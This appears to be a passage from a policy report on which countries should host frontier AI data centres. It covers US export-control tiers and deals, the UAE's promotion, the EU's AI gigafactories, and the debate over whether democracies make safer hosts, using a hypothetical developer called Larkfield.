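A better reply to the charge of bias is to ask narrower questions that a sceptic could check in the public record. These include whether a company can sue the government and whether one has ever won on a matter that ministers cared about. If one has, the next questions are whether the government obeyed the ruling and whether the legislature left it alone.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the United States' steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, the Supreme Court ruled against him on 2 June, and the government returned the mills. As a strategic industrial site, a data centre is similar enough to a steel mill for the case to be useful evidence of American courts' willingness to rule against a president who seizes one, at least in 1952.

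At the other extreme, in November 2017 Saudi authorities held scores of princes, officials and businessmen in a Riyadh hotel and released most of them after financial settlements instead of trials. A company can sue a ministry in Saudi Arabia's administrative court, so the country would pass if the first question were the only test. China also has a law that lets citizens and companies sue officials, but in 2017 the head of its Supreme People's Court publicly condemned judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea.

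The last question, about the legislature, catches some countries with much better reputations.

- **United Kingdom.** In 1964 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the government owed compensation to the Burmah Oil Company, whose installations British forces had destroyed in 1942 to keep them from the Japanese. Parliament passed the War Damage Act 1965, which abolished the right to that compensation retroactively.
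- **Singapore.** In December 1988 the Court of Appeal held that judges could review whether the government had good grounds to detain people without trial. Within weeks, parliament changed the constitution and the security law to stop them.
- **India.** In January 2012 the Supreme Court rejected a tax demand of about $2 billion against Vodafone. Parliament changed the tax law retroactively the same year. Vodafone won again before an international tribunal in 2020, and India repealed the retroactive tax in 2021.

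All three legislatures passed retroactive laws, as Fuller's King Rex did. Burmah Oil should worry Larkfield most, because the UK government destroyed a strategic site in wartime and then passed a law to avoid paying compensation. One case from the 1960s doesn't make the UK an unsafe host, but it suggests that a company should ask about emergencies separately from ordinary disputes.

These questions can be checked, but someone has to choose them, and they suit companies. A country might treat foreign investors very well and its own journalists very badly. Access to international arbitration shows how large that gap can be. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and China all belong to the World Bank's convention on investment disputes, but India does not. The convention lets a foreign investor enforce an award against a state that has agreed to arbitrate. By that measure alone, Saudi Arabia looks like a safer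 host than India, although an award only provides money, which would not help much if someone had already copied the model weights.

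## How governments have sorted countries in practice

A government that controls AI chip exports has to write down which countries may buy the chips and on what terms. These lists are better evidence of its criteria than its speeches are. The United States has produced several since January 2025, and a country's place on one list poorly predicts its place on the next.

### The Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule. The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, and sorted other countries into three tiers.

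- **Tier 1** had 18 members: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Buyers there faced few restrictions.
- **Tier 2** had about 120 members, by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025). India, Israel, Singapore, Poland, the UAE and Saudi Arabia were all in it. Ordinary buyers in each country had to share a quota of roughly 50,000 H100s up to the end of 2027, although orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence.
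- **Tier 3** was China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and the other countries under an American arms embargo. They could buy almost nothing.

BIS gave two grounds for favouring the 18. Their governments had taken measures to stop advanced technology from being diverted, meaning resold or passed on to someone the United States would have refused. Their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the common security interests of the United States and its partners. BIS did not include elections, courts or rights in these grounds.

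BIS probably chose the 18 Tier 1 countries because it trusted their export controls more than other governments', and because several of them make machines or parts that the chip industry can't do without. All 18 are democracies, but democracy alone doesn't explain the list, and neither does alliance membership. Tier 2 included 17 of the EU's 27 members and 19 of NATO's 32, so Estonia and Portugal were under the same kind of quota as Saudi Arabia. Ireland, which belongs to no military alliance, was in Tier 1.

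A company could escape the national quotas by becoming a "universal validated end user", a status open to companies based in the United States or Tier 1 that met security standards. In return, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) notes, it had to accept limits on where it put its computing power. The table shows those limits for an American company that owns one million identical chips. (The limits applied to computing power, so a company with several kinds of chip would have had to convert them first.)

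| Where the chips are | Limit | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | 500,000 or more |
| United States and Tier 1 together | At least 75% | 750,000 or more |
| All of Tier 2 together | At most 25% | 250,000 or fewer |
| Any one Tier 2 country | At most 7% | 70,000 or fewer |

The company would need at least four Tier 2 countries to use its whole allowance, because three at their maximum would hold only 210,000 chips. Once it had 70,000 chips near Abu Dhabi, it would have to add about 13 elsewhere for each one it added there. A British company with the same status would have been exempt from the 50% requirement but not the others.

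These percentages are a separate criterion because they would have limited any single Tier 2 host's leverage over an American developer, however friendly or well governed the host was.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. BIS complained that the tiers had insulted dozens of friendly countries by ranking them second. The rule is therefore good evidence of how one administration wanted to rank countries, but it can't show what effects the ranking would have had.

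### Deals in place of tiers

In Riyadh that same day, Trump criticised Westerners who lecture the Gulf on how to live. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, he announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus that G42, an Emirati AI company, would build largely for American cloud companies to use. Reuters reported a preliminary plan to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. Under the Diffusion Rule, an American company with a million chips could have placed 70,000 in the country.

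In return, the UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, prevent diversion, and invest in data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. None of the published terms concerned how either country is governed.

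The administration also set out to sell American AI more widely. A July 2025 executive order created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and name the countries they want to sell them to. The Commerce Department selects priority packages, which can then get government loans and diplomatic help. The order has no list of eligible countries and no political test, though every package must comply with export controls. One of its stated aims is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries, and selling to an undecided or unfriendly government may serve that aim better than selling to a close ally.

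### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on the supply chains behind AI, is the closest thing to an American club of AI partners. Eight governments joined the United States at its first summit in December 2025, according to KBS World's *US-Led AI Supply Chain Coalition Resolves to Pursue Cooperation*, and all but the UAE and the Netherlands signed its declaration. The founders were therefore the United States, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Israel and Singapore. BIS had put Israel and Singapore in Tier 2 eleven months earlier.

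Qatar signed the Pax Silica declaration on 12 January 2026, MeriTalk reports, and the UAE and India joined later. The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June, as it announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). According to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026), the declaration had 25 signatories by August, and 35 countries had signed a separate "AI Opportunity Statement". This seems to be the text described in MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), in which governments commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. Like the OECD's principles, the statement is a set of common commitments about AI, but a government that regulates AI firmly to protect its citizens' rights might satisfy the OECD's principles better.

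On 15 November 2026 the United States signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration, with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the UK. The signatories agreed that they shared the task of protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, and resolved to set up working groups, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that they also promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI.) The Financial Times reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would follow a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

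In their preamble, the signatories appeal to their "shared interest in the sovereignty, security, and prosperity of our peoples" and do not mention democracy. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, responded that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines. But the signatories share no obvious ideology. Freedom House rates the UK and the UAE very differently, and the two are linked here by their relationships with Washington and a wish to depend less on Chinese suppliers.

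### The UAE's promotion

American export law sorts countries into lettered groups. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the UAE was in Country Group B until July 2026, which made some exports to it exempt from licensing. It was also in two groups that remove some exemptions because of concerns about chemical and biological weapons (D:3) and missiles (D:4). It was not in D:5, which covers countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

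On 10 July 2026 BIS removed the UAE from both D groups and added it to A:5, which gets the most generous exemptions of any group. The earlier members of A:5, which include France, the UK, India, Hungary and Turkey, all hold multi-party national elections, regardless of how raters judge some of those elections. The UAE holds no such elections, and it belongs to none of the four international arrangements listed in the same chart, through which governments coordinate their controls on weapons and related technology.

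BIS explained the promotion mostly by strategic alignment. It cited decades of cooperation against Iran and the groups it supports, the 2024 defence partnership, and Emirati help in Epic Fury, a recent American military operation. It also cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, trade between the two countries, and the UAE's export controls, which an American officer stationed there helps to monitor. It did not mention elections, courts or civil liberties.

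Yet A:5 did not open the whole country to AI chips. National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) objects to press reports that described advanced computing hardware as now licence-free for the UAE. BIS kept the licence requirement for advanced chips and exempted certain buyers:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors.
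- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027.

The two Emirati companies must become American companies by that date or apply to keep their exemption. Becoming American would put them under the nationality principle, which would give the US government more control over their chips than export law alone does.

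If the cloud company that owns Larkfield's training chips is one of the eight, it can probably import more of them without a licence. A smaller American rival on the next plot would have to apply, and officials in Washington would judge its compliance record, even though both companies would be in the UAE, under the same constitution and courts.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule to limit Chinese companies' rental of advanced chips in other countries, and it took effect three days later. The rule also formally abolished the Diffusion Rule, which BIS had stopped defending eighteen months earlier.

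Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the D:5 countries, which include China, Belarus, Cuba, Iran and North Korea. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. That equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

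Suppose Larkfield's cloud company rents 1,000 H100s near Paris to the French subsidiary of a Beijing firm. A supplier that knows this needs a licence to send additional advanced chips to that data centre, even though France is an ally and was in Tier 1. This control would not apply if the cloud company rented out only 500. Splitting the 1,000 chips equally between Paris and Lyon and running them as one system would not avoid the threshold, because BIS counts linked sites together.

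The rule also covers indirect access. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a licence may be necessary when a data centre's customer comes from an unrestricted country but trains a model for a Chinese company. Suppliers must find out how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't tell them, BIS presumes that the suppliers know of a forbidden use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre may also need permission if it starts serving a Chinese company years after its chips arrived. Systems that only recommend products or content to users are exempt.

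All of this tests customers and safeguards, and the result would be the same in a democracy as in a monarchy. The attention to people who never touch the chips is new, but BIS was already looking at where companies are headquartered. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) dates the licence requirement for companies based in D:5 countries to November 2023.

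The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control remote access to chips, as it controls shipments. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it stalled in the Senate. BIS's rule instead regulates the delivery or transfer of chips and treats their rental as a reason to require a licence. A cloud company challenging the rule might argue that BIS had regulated a service without Congress's permission, and the unpassed bill would help its case. BIS could answer that it has long restricted goods according to how the buyer will use them. No court has settled the matter, so the customer test has a less secure legal basis than the old lists of countries.

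### Singapore, one day later

BIS still restricts chips partly by destination. The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries that already needed one. Companies headquartered in the United States can still bring chips into the five countries if they report monthly, according to Katten.

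The countries were named because they posed a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary may name more later. Concern about Malaysia had long focused on who its data centres' customers were. In January 2025, on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described about three gigawatts of new data-centre capacity there, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

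Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before. It is a founder of Pax Silica, its courts rate above those of most of Europe, and American forces use its bases, but it was still put on a list of countries where chips tend to go missing. Israel is also a founder, but Holland & Knight points out that its chip designers cannot become "authorized". BIS offers this status to designers from certain countries, and it makes it easier for a factory to ship the chips it makes for them.

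BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allows some chip sales to China to be considered case by case, where the agency had previously presumed it would refuse them. The conditions include limits on volume, independent testing and checks on customers. Strategic alignment is therefore not the only criterion, since the US will consider some sales to its main rival and still requires a licence for Singapore.

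### The EU's gigafactories

The European Union, by contrast, is choosing sites to decide where to spend public money. Its planned AI gigafactories are data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. The European Commission has proposed a €20 billion fund to help build up to five. By June 2025 it had received 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 sites in 16 member states.

Gigafactories must be in the EU, so a state that wants one has usually already passed a substantive test of shared values. Since 1993 the EU has required applicants for membership to have stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law and human rights, and every member is bound by the European Convention on Human Rights.

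Hungary passed that test when it joined the EU, and the EU's treaties do not allow a member to be expelled, so Hungary can offer a site despite its low score for liberal democracy. The EU can withhold money from a member when breaches of the rule of law put the EU's budget at risk, and in December 2022 it suspended about €6.3 billion of Hungary's funding on this ground. Such a penalty could make a Hungarian gigafactory harder to fund, but it would not make Hungary ineligible.

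Ownership is a separate condition. Under the EU's main funding law for digital projects, the Commission can, for security reasons, exclude companies controlled from outside the Union or admit them only with guarantees. A German-owned operator in Budapest could therefore be more acceptable than an American-owned one in Paris. The EU and BIS both worry about a company's nationality as well as its location, and the EU would prefer European operators while BIS would prefer American ones. Neither can get its preference everywhere, and the EU can't yet extend its own to the chips, which would mostly be American designs.

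### Has alignment displaced democracy?

The table applies three of the American lists to the countries compared earlier, leaving out the United States itself.

| Country | Diffusion Rule tier, January 2025 | Signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026 | Needs a licence for advanced chips as a destination, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1 | Yes | No |
| France | 1 | No | No |
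| India | 2 | Yes | No |
| Singapore | 2 | Yes | Yes, except for US-headquartered buyers that report |
| Hungary | 2 | No | No |
| UAE | 2 | Yes | Yes, except for approved buyers |
| Saudi Arabia | 2 | No | Yes |
| China | 3 | No | Yes |

Many people describe the change since January 2025 as a move from a club of democracies to a club of strategic partners. The UAE fits this description. No autocracy was in Tier 1, but eighteen months later the UAE was in A:5, for mainly military and commercial reasons. Pax Silica fits too, since Qatar could join without changing how it is governed.

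It is less accurate about the starting point. BIS never required countries to be democracies to qualify for Tier 1, and it excluded more NATO members from the tier than it included. At most, democracy correlated with the criteria BIS did use. The Diffusion Rule also did not treat the UAE as a pariah, since Emirati buyers had a quota and could seek approval to exceed it.

The last column is the hardest to explain by alignment. It follows BIS's guess about where chips leak to China, together with older export-control groups that BIS drew up long before there was demand for frontier data centres. It doesn't follow liberal democracy, on which Singapore and Hungary score almost the same, or the rule of law, on which Singapore is far ahead. Exemptions for American and approved buyers also mean that two companies in the same city can be treated differently.

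Of the five meanings of shared values, strategic alignment best explains who gets invited to sign American declarations, and it also explains the UAE's promotion. The AI Opportunity Statement lists common principles for AI, mainly light regulation. Only the EU's siting condition depends on democracy, courts and human-rights commitments, and it does so through membership. None of the five meanings explains the November chip rule, which can cut off the supply of chips to a data centre in Paris because of one tenant but let one in Abu Dhabi keep its supply because of which company owns the servers.

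## The argument that democracies should host frontier AI

The US government's country lists mostly reflect alliances, smuggling and customers. Some people argue that a country's form of government should itself count when governments and companies choose hosts. Their argument has three premises.

1. A country that hosts frontier AI gains real power over it.
2. Democracies are likelier than autocracies to use that power acceptably.
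3. Decisions about sites can change how much of that power democracies and autocracies have.
4. So governments and companies should prefer democracies as hosts.

"Democracy" in this argument has to mean liberal democracy, because most of the support for premise 2 comes from courts and civil liberties, not from elections alone. The conclusion is only a preference for democracies, so someone could accept it and still approve a site in an autocracy for a strong enough reason.

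Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He thought that the clusters then being planned might train superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and that superintelligence would decide military contests. He wanted the clusters in the United States or close democratic allies, because a dictatorship that hosted one might steal the weights or seize the machines. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente" of democracies in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). It would secure the AI supply chain, keep chips from adversaries, and offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. The essay is about which countries lead in AI, and it is relevant to where data centers are built only if premise 1 is true.

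The fullest statement is the Carnegie paper by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, which defends all three premises.

### What a host can and can't do

The table applies the host powers that Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe to Larkfield's training cluster near Abu Dhabi. It also covers the power to cut a site off.

| Power | What the Emirati government could do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
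| Tax | Take a share of the site's income | Larkfield can put its next cluster elsewhere |
| Inspect | Send officials into the building | Stored weights are probably encrypted, and the American cloud company has the keys |
| Attach conditions | Demand a local partner, or that data stay in the country | American law may forbid Larkfield to accept |
| Cut off | Order the electricity supplier to disconnect the site | The Emirates lose the income and the use of the chips |

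Phillips-Robins and colleagues concede that a host country does not automatically control the models trained in its territory. The UAE could not make Larkfield's researchers in London train the model differently, and it would need American permission to replace most of the chips. Even if it obtained a working copy of the model, the copy would fall behind without the developer's updates.

The host's bargaining power also changes over time. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how a host has to attract a foreign mining company before it builds a mine, but can demand more afterwards because the company can't move the mine. A completed data centre gives its host similar power at first. But copper remains usable for decades, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that operators replace AI chips every four years. The host therefore soon needs the company to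 invest again and the US government to grant another export licence.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also expect hosts to have a substantial say over which safety tests a model must pass and what values it contains. This is the weakest part of their case for premise 1, because countries get much of that influence from their markets. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that companies offer in the EU, wherever they trained them, and China's rules cover services offered to the public in China. A small country with a huge cluster might get more say than its market alone would give it, but only if developers believed it would obstruct them.

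Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a bloc of hosts to OPEC, the group of oil exporters, and suggest that a host with even a single-digit share of the world's compute could do real harm if it could credibly threaten to go offline. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* is more doubtful about the comparison. Compute depends on several chokepoints, including chips, software and energy, so no country can capture the supply in one place as an oil state can. An oil exporter that stops pumping also keeps its oil, whereas the chips in a switched-off cluster lose value every month. A government might still switch off a cluster in a war or a serious diplomatic crisis, when money matters less.

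Premise 1 is therefore true of the power to obstruct a frontier project, and much less true of the power to steer one.

### Would democracies use this power better?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that AI could free authoritarian rulers from two constraints. Economic growth has required skilled workers, who may demand political rights, and a strong army may become a rival to the ruler. Automation would reduce rulers' need for these workers and perhaps for soldiers, while AI surveillance would make it cheaper to find and punish critics. Many authoritarian governments, including China's, already spend as much on domestic security as on external defence. They add that such governments are more likely to hide accidents. How easily a government can do so depends on who can inspect a site and report on it.

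The surveillance evidence doesn't fit premise 1 very well. A secret police force can buy software, rent a model that runs abroad, or run a freely available model on a modest number of chips, so it doesn't need a frontier cluster in its own country. The power to tax or disconnect a cluster also doesn't let a government use the AI running on it. The evidence is therefore a better reason to be careful about customers than about hosts. The exception is a hosting deal that also gives the host chips of its own, such as the Emirati deal, whose preliminary plan set aside a fifth of the imported chips for G42.

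How a government treats a company it can hurt matters more for the power to obstruct. Truman gave the steel mills back when the Supreme Court ruled against him, whereas the businessmen in the Riyadh hotel had no comparable court to turn to. This evidence makes premise 2 look fairly strong, at least for the countries at either end of the scale.

One objection is that democracies misuse technology too. The US National Security Agency secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk for more than a decade. The public learned of this in 2013 only because Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents about it. An appeals court found the practice unlawful in May 2015, and Congress voted to end it the next month. Democracies also put pressure on AI developers. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US Department of War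 formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

These cases don't refute premise 2, because it is a comparison. The phone-records case partly supports it, because a court and a legislature eventually stopped the programme, though they acted only after an illegal leak. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence staff had helped the UAE government hack the phones of activists and journalists, and no Emirati court or parliament stopped the hacking.

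Broader evidence also favours the premise, though not at every level of democracy. *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights* (2004), by Christian Davenport and David Armstrong, compared countries between 1976 and 1996. It found that more democracy went with less repression above a fairly high level of democracy, but made no discernible difference below it. If the same is true of AI, premise 2 supports preferring France to the UAE but gives little reason to prefer a weak autocracy to a harsh one.

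Democratic checks on what counts as "acceptable" use mostly protect a country's own citizens, and American surveillance law has long protected Americans much better than foreigners abroad. If Larkfield moved its Paris cluster to Virginia, its German customers would gain nothing from Virginians' right to vote and might lose some of the protection that European law gives them now.

### Does refusing a site deny anyone capability?

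Suppose the US government stops Larkfield's cloud company from sending 50,000 more chips to Abu Dhabi. If the chips go to Texas instead, the world has the same amount of compute and the Emirati government physically controls less of it, so premise 3 holds. If no site in Texas has spare electricity, the chips may sit in a warehouse for a year, in which case the refusal mainly hurts Larkfield. Either way, Emirati customers can still use Larkfield's models over the internet, so the refusal takes away only physical control.

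In May 2025, a chip not sold to the Gulf seemed likely to end up in a data center somewhere like Texas. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, argued that developers were competing for every available chip, so each one sold to a Gulf company was one fewer for an American company. They thought American power shortages were largely caused by permitting, which governments could fix. If governments couldn't fix it, they argued, companies could build in Australia, Canada, Finland or Norway.

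Power and politics have since become more serious obstacles. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area. In a separate survey, local opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months. This makes it less safe to assume that a cluster refused elsewhere will soon be built in a democracy, though it doesn't make the Gulf the only alternative.

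The UAE's promise of matching investment in American data centres complicates the comparison further. According to Al Majalla's *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy*, Washington has tied the growth of the Emirati sites to that investment. Refusing the Emirati sites would also reduce compute in the United States if the American data centres would not otherwise exist, but the condition changes little if American companies would have built them anyway with other funding. Nobody can observe which is the case, and the answer probably varies by site.

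A single site is also a small part of the world's AI data centre capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centres will use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. At that level, a 1-gigawatt site would be less than 1% of the total, and the planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi less than 5%. Premise 3 is more convincing for a policy that covers many sites. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue for such a policy by warning of a race to the bottom. If one developer uses cheap Gulf energy and capital, its rivals will feel pressure to follow, even if all of them would rather build at home.

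American policy towards China also weakens the premise. On 20 November 2026, Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report of newly approved sales. If Washington lets Chinese companies buy such chips directly, refusing a Gulf site because China might access its chips protects less than it once did.

### Carnegie's coalition

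Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to act together because any single refusal or approval has little effect. Their "compute coalition" would be a loose network with no formal organisation, and its members would not have to agree on every AI policy. Its aim would be to keep democracies ahead, which would not require speeding up AI overall.

Members would contribute different things, such as European capital, Canada's hydroelectric power, northern Europe's cool climate and Australia's sunshine. Spreading the sites would also reduce the damage from losing any one of them, and might calm voters who feel their region is carrying the whole burden. Governments could fast-track one another's investments and recognise one another's safety tests. More ambitiously, they could design export rules that favour members. The paper offers the Diffusion Rule as one model, but suggests that a version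 negotiated with allies would last longer than one Washington imposed.

The coalition depends on India for its electricity total. With India, its members would generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone and well over China's total. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call India a democracy, but Nord and colleagues class it as an autocracy. A coalition limited to countries democratic enough for premise 2 to apply might have to exclude India, so including it probably means choosing members partly for strategic alignment.

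The authors still recommend working with Gulf governments, but without depending heavily on them, citing the governments' ties to China, their interest in AI for social control and the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026. They also doubt that the region could build enough capacity. Running 100 gigawatts of data centres for a year would take about 876 terawatt-hours of electricity, while the six Gulf monarchies generated just over 800 in 2023.

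### Soliman's objection

Mohammed Soliman, of the Middle East Institute in Washington, rejects the argument's comparison between building in autocracies and building in democracies. In *Why the US should build data centers in Dubai and Riyadh* (2025), he points out that Saudi Arabia and the UAE have already shown they prefer the American side by working with American companies and investing in American AI infrastructure. He warns that if Washington turns them away because they are autocracies, China will take its place. The alternative to an American cluster in Riyadh would then be a Chinese cluster there, not an American one in Texas or Finland.

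This objection is fully consistent with premises 1 and 2. If autocracies are likely to misuse AI, it is better for the company that holds the passwords to answer to American courts and export officials than to Chinese ones. American engineers on site might also notice misuse that nobody at a Chinese-run site would report. Soliman expects the Gulf's data centres to serve emerging markets across Asia and Africa, so refusing a Gulf host could mean losing those customers as well.

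There is some evidence for his view. Computer Weekly's *Autocratic UAE gets democratic artificial intelligence* reports that G42 cut its ties with Huawei, the Chinese technology company, to get a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. Valentin Weber, who studies the spread of Chinese surveillance technology, told the magazine that American involvement would reduce the use of Chinese technology in the UAE, though existing Chinese surveillance systems would remain for some time. But American restrictions have also driven buyers towards Chinese suppliers. According to War on the Rocks, a defence-policy site, extra American checks on cloud customers made Huawei's data centres in Riyadh more attractive, because they were local and easier to buy from.

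Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had answered the objection two months before Soliman's article appeared. They wrote that China could not make enough advanced AI chips for its own companies, so it could not offer the Gulf states a better deal, and Washington could bargain hard. They proposed letting American companies build some data centres in the Gulf, but not their largest and most sophisticated ones, and allowing Emirati companies only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. In return, the Gulf states would stop investing in Chinese AI and chipmaking, and would let American officials verify how they used American systems. The plan for a 5-gigawatt campus, announced a week later, was far more generous than their proposal.

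### What China could offer in late 2026

The answer about chips still largely holds. In September 2026 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company could not meet demand inside China and had no plan for a full international expansion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. It was sending limited volumes to a few countries where demand was especially strong. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* adds that Huawei had just raised the price of one of its chips by 60% because components were scarce. It was also looking at markets in Malaysia and Egypt as part of a Beijing-backed campaign to sell Chinese technology abroad.

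A rough calculation shows how far China was from replacing the American offer. Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The preliminary American plan would have let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. On published figures for one common kind of calculation, a 950PR does 1 unit of work in the time that Nvidia's B300 does 10. So

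500,000 × 10 = 5,000,000 for the UAE's yearly allowance

750,000 × 1 = 750,000 for Huawei's whole planned output of the 950PR

The allowance is nearly seven times as large. Nvidia's figures often assume a shortcut that many programs can't use, which could halve the ratio. The UAE may also never receive that many chips. But Huawei could hardly have matched the offer even if it had sent the UAE every 950PR it made. This could change if Chinese factories expand quickly, or if imports of American chips free some of Huawei's for export.

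The answer is weaker for models and cloud services, because China can export a model without exporting a chip. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) says that American chip policy may struggle to counter cheap, capable Chinese open models. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have also built data centres and telecom networks in the Gulf over nearly a decade. Computer Weekly reports that governments across the Middle East and Asia were already running the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers because local law prevented them from using American services hosted abroad.

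A Gulf government's threat to build a frontier cluster with China is therefore still mostly a bluff, but a threat to run its ministries on Chinese models is credible. Hosting an American cluster may not prevent a government from using Chinese models. Saudi Arabia's Humain has American permission to buy American chips, yet Saudi Arabia turned to MiniMax, a Chinese developer, for an Arabic model, according to a headline carried by Al-Monitor's *China holds its ground in Middle East AI race* (2026). Soliman's objection is strongest for ordinary AI services, which hardly need a frontier training site.

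### Stargate UAE

On 7 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help other countries build AI infrastructure on what it called "democratic AI rails". OpenAI planned to build and run data centres with partner countries and offer their citizens local versions of ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025). The first partner was the UAE, which is an autocracy.

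Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt data centre inside the 5-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi. OpenAI claimed it could serve up to half the world's population, within a 2,000-mile radius, according to Capacity Media's *OpenAI to open first international Stargate data centre in UAE*. At full size it would match the largest cluster in Epoch AI's records as of March 2026. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* reported in October 2026 that the first 200 megawatts were almost finished, and quoted an executive at a state-owned AI company as saying work had never stopped during the war.

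Belshaw's *Authoritarian versions of AI used to consolidate power* quotes OpenAI's examples of what makes AI democratic, which are people's freedom to choose how they use and direct AI, preventing governments from using AI to amass control, and free competition. These describe how people and governments use AI, so a site in an autocracy could in principle satisfy them. In another document, OpenAI listed a coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI" among its aims. In *Open weights and AI for all*, it later described the programme as building on "US-led rails". By then "democratic" seemed to refer mostly to who had built the technology.

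The UAE is a hard place to succeed, even by the company's own definition. The Atlantic Council's *American AI leadership can open a new chapter for Middle East integration*, which supports the project, predicts that a regional version of ChatGPT will run across the Emirati government. Jan Völkel, a political scientist who monitors the region, told Computer Weekly that the UAE had invested in AI partly to watch journalists and critics online more efficiently. The head of a political consultancy, who asked not to be named, expected OpenAI to adapt its model to local rules, including existing limits on speech. A fair test would be whether the model gives an Emirati in Abu Dhabi the same answer about the ruling families that it gives a user in Paris. Little could be tested in October because the first phase was still unfinished.

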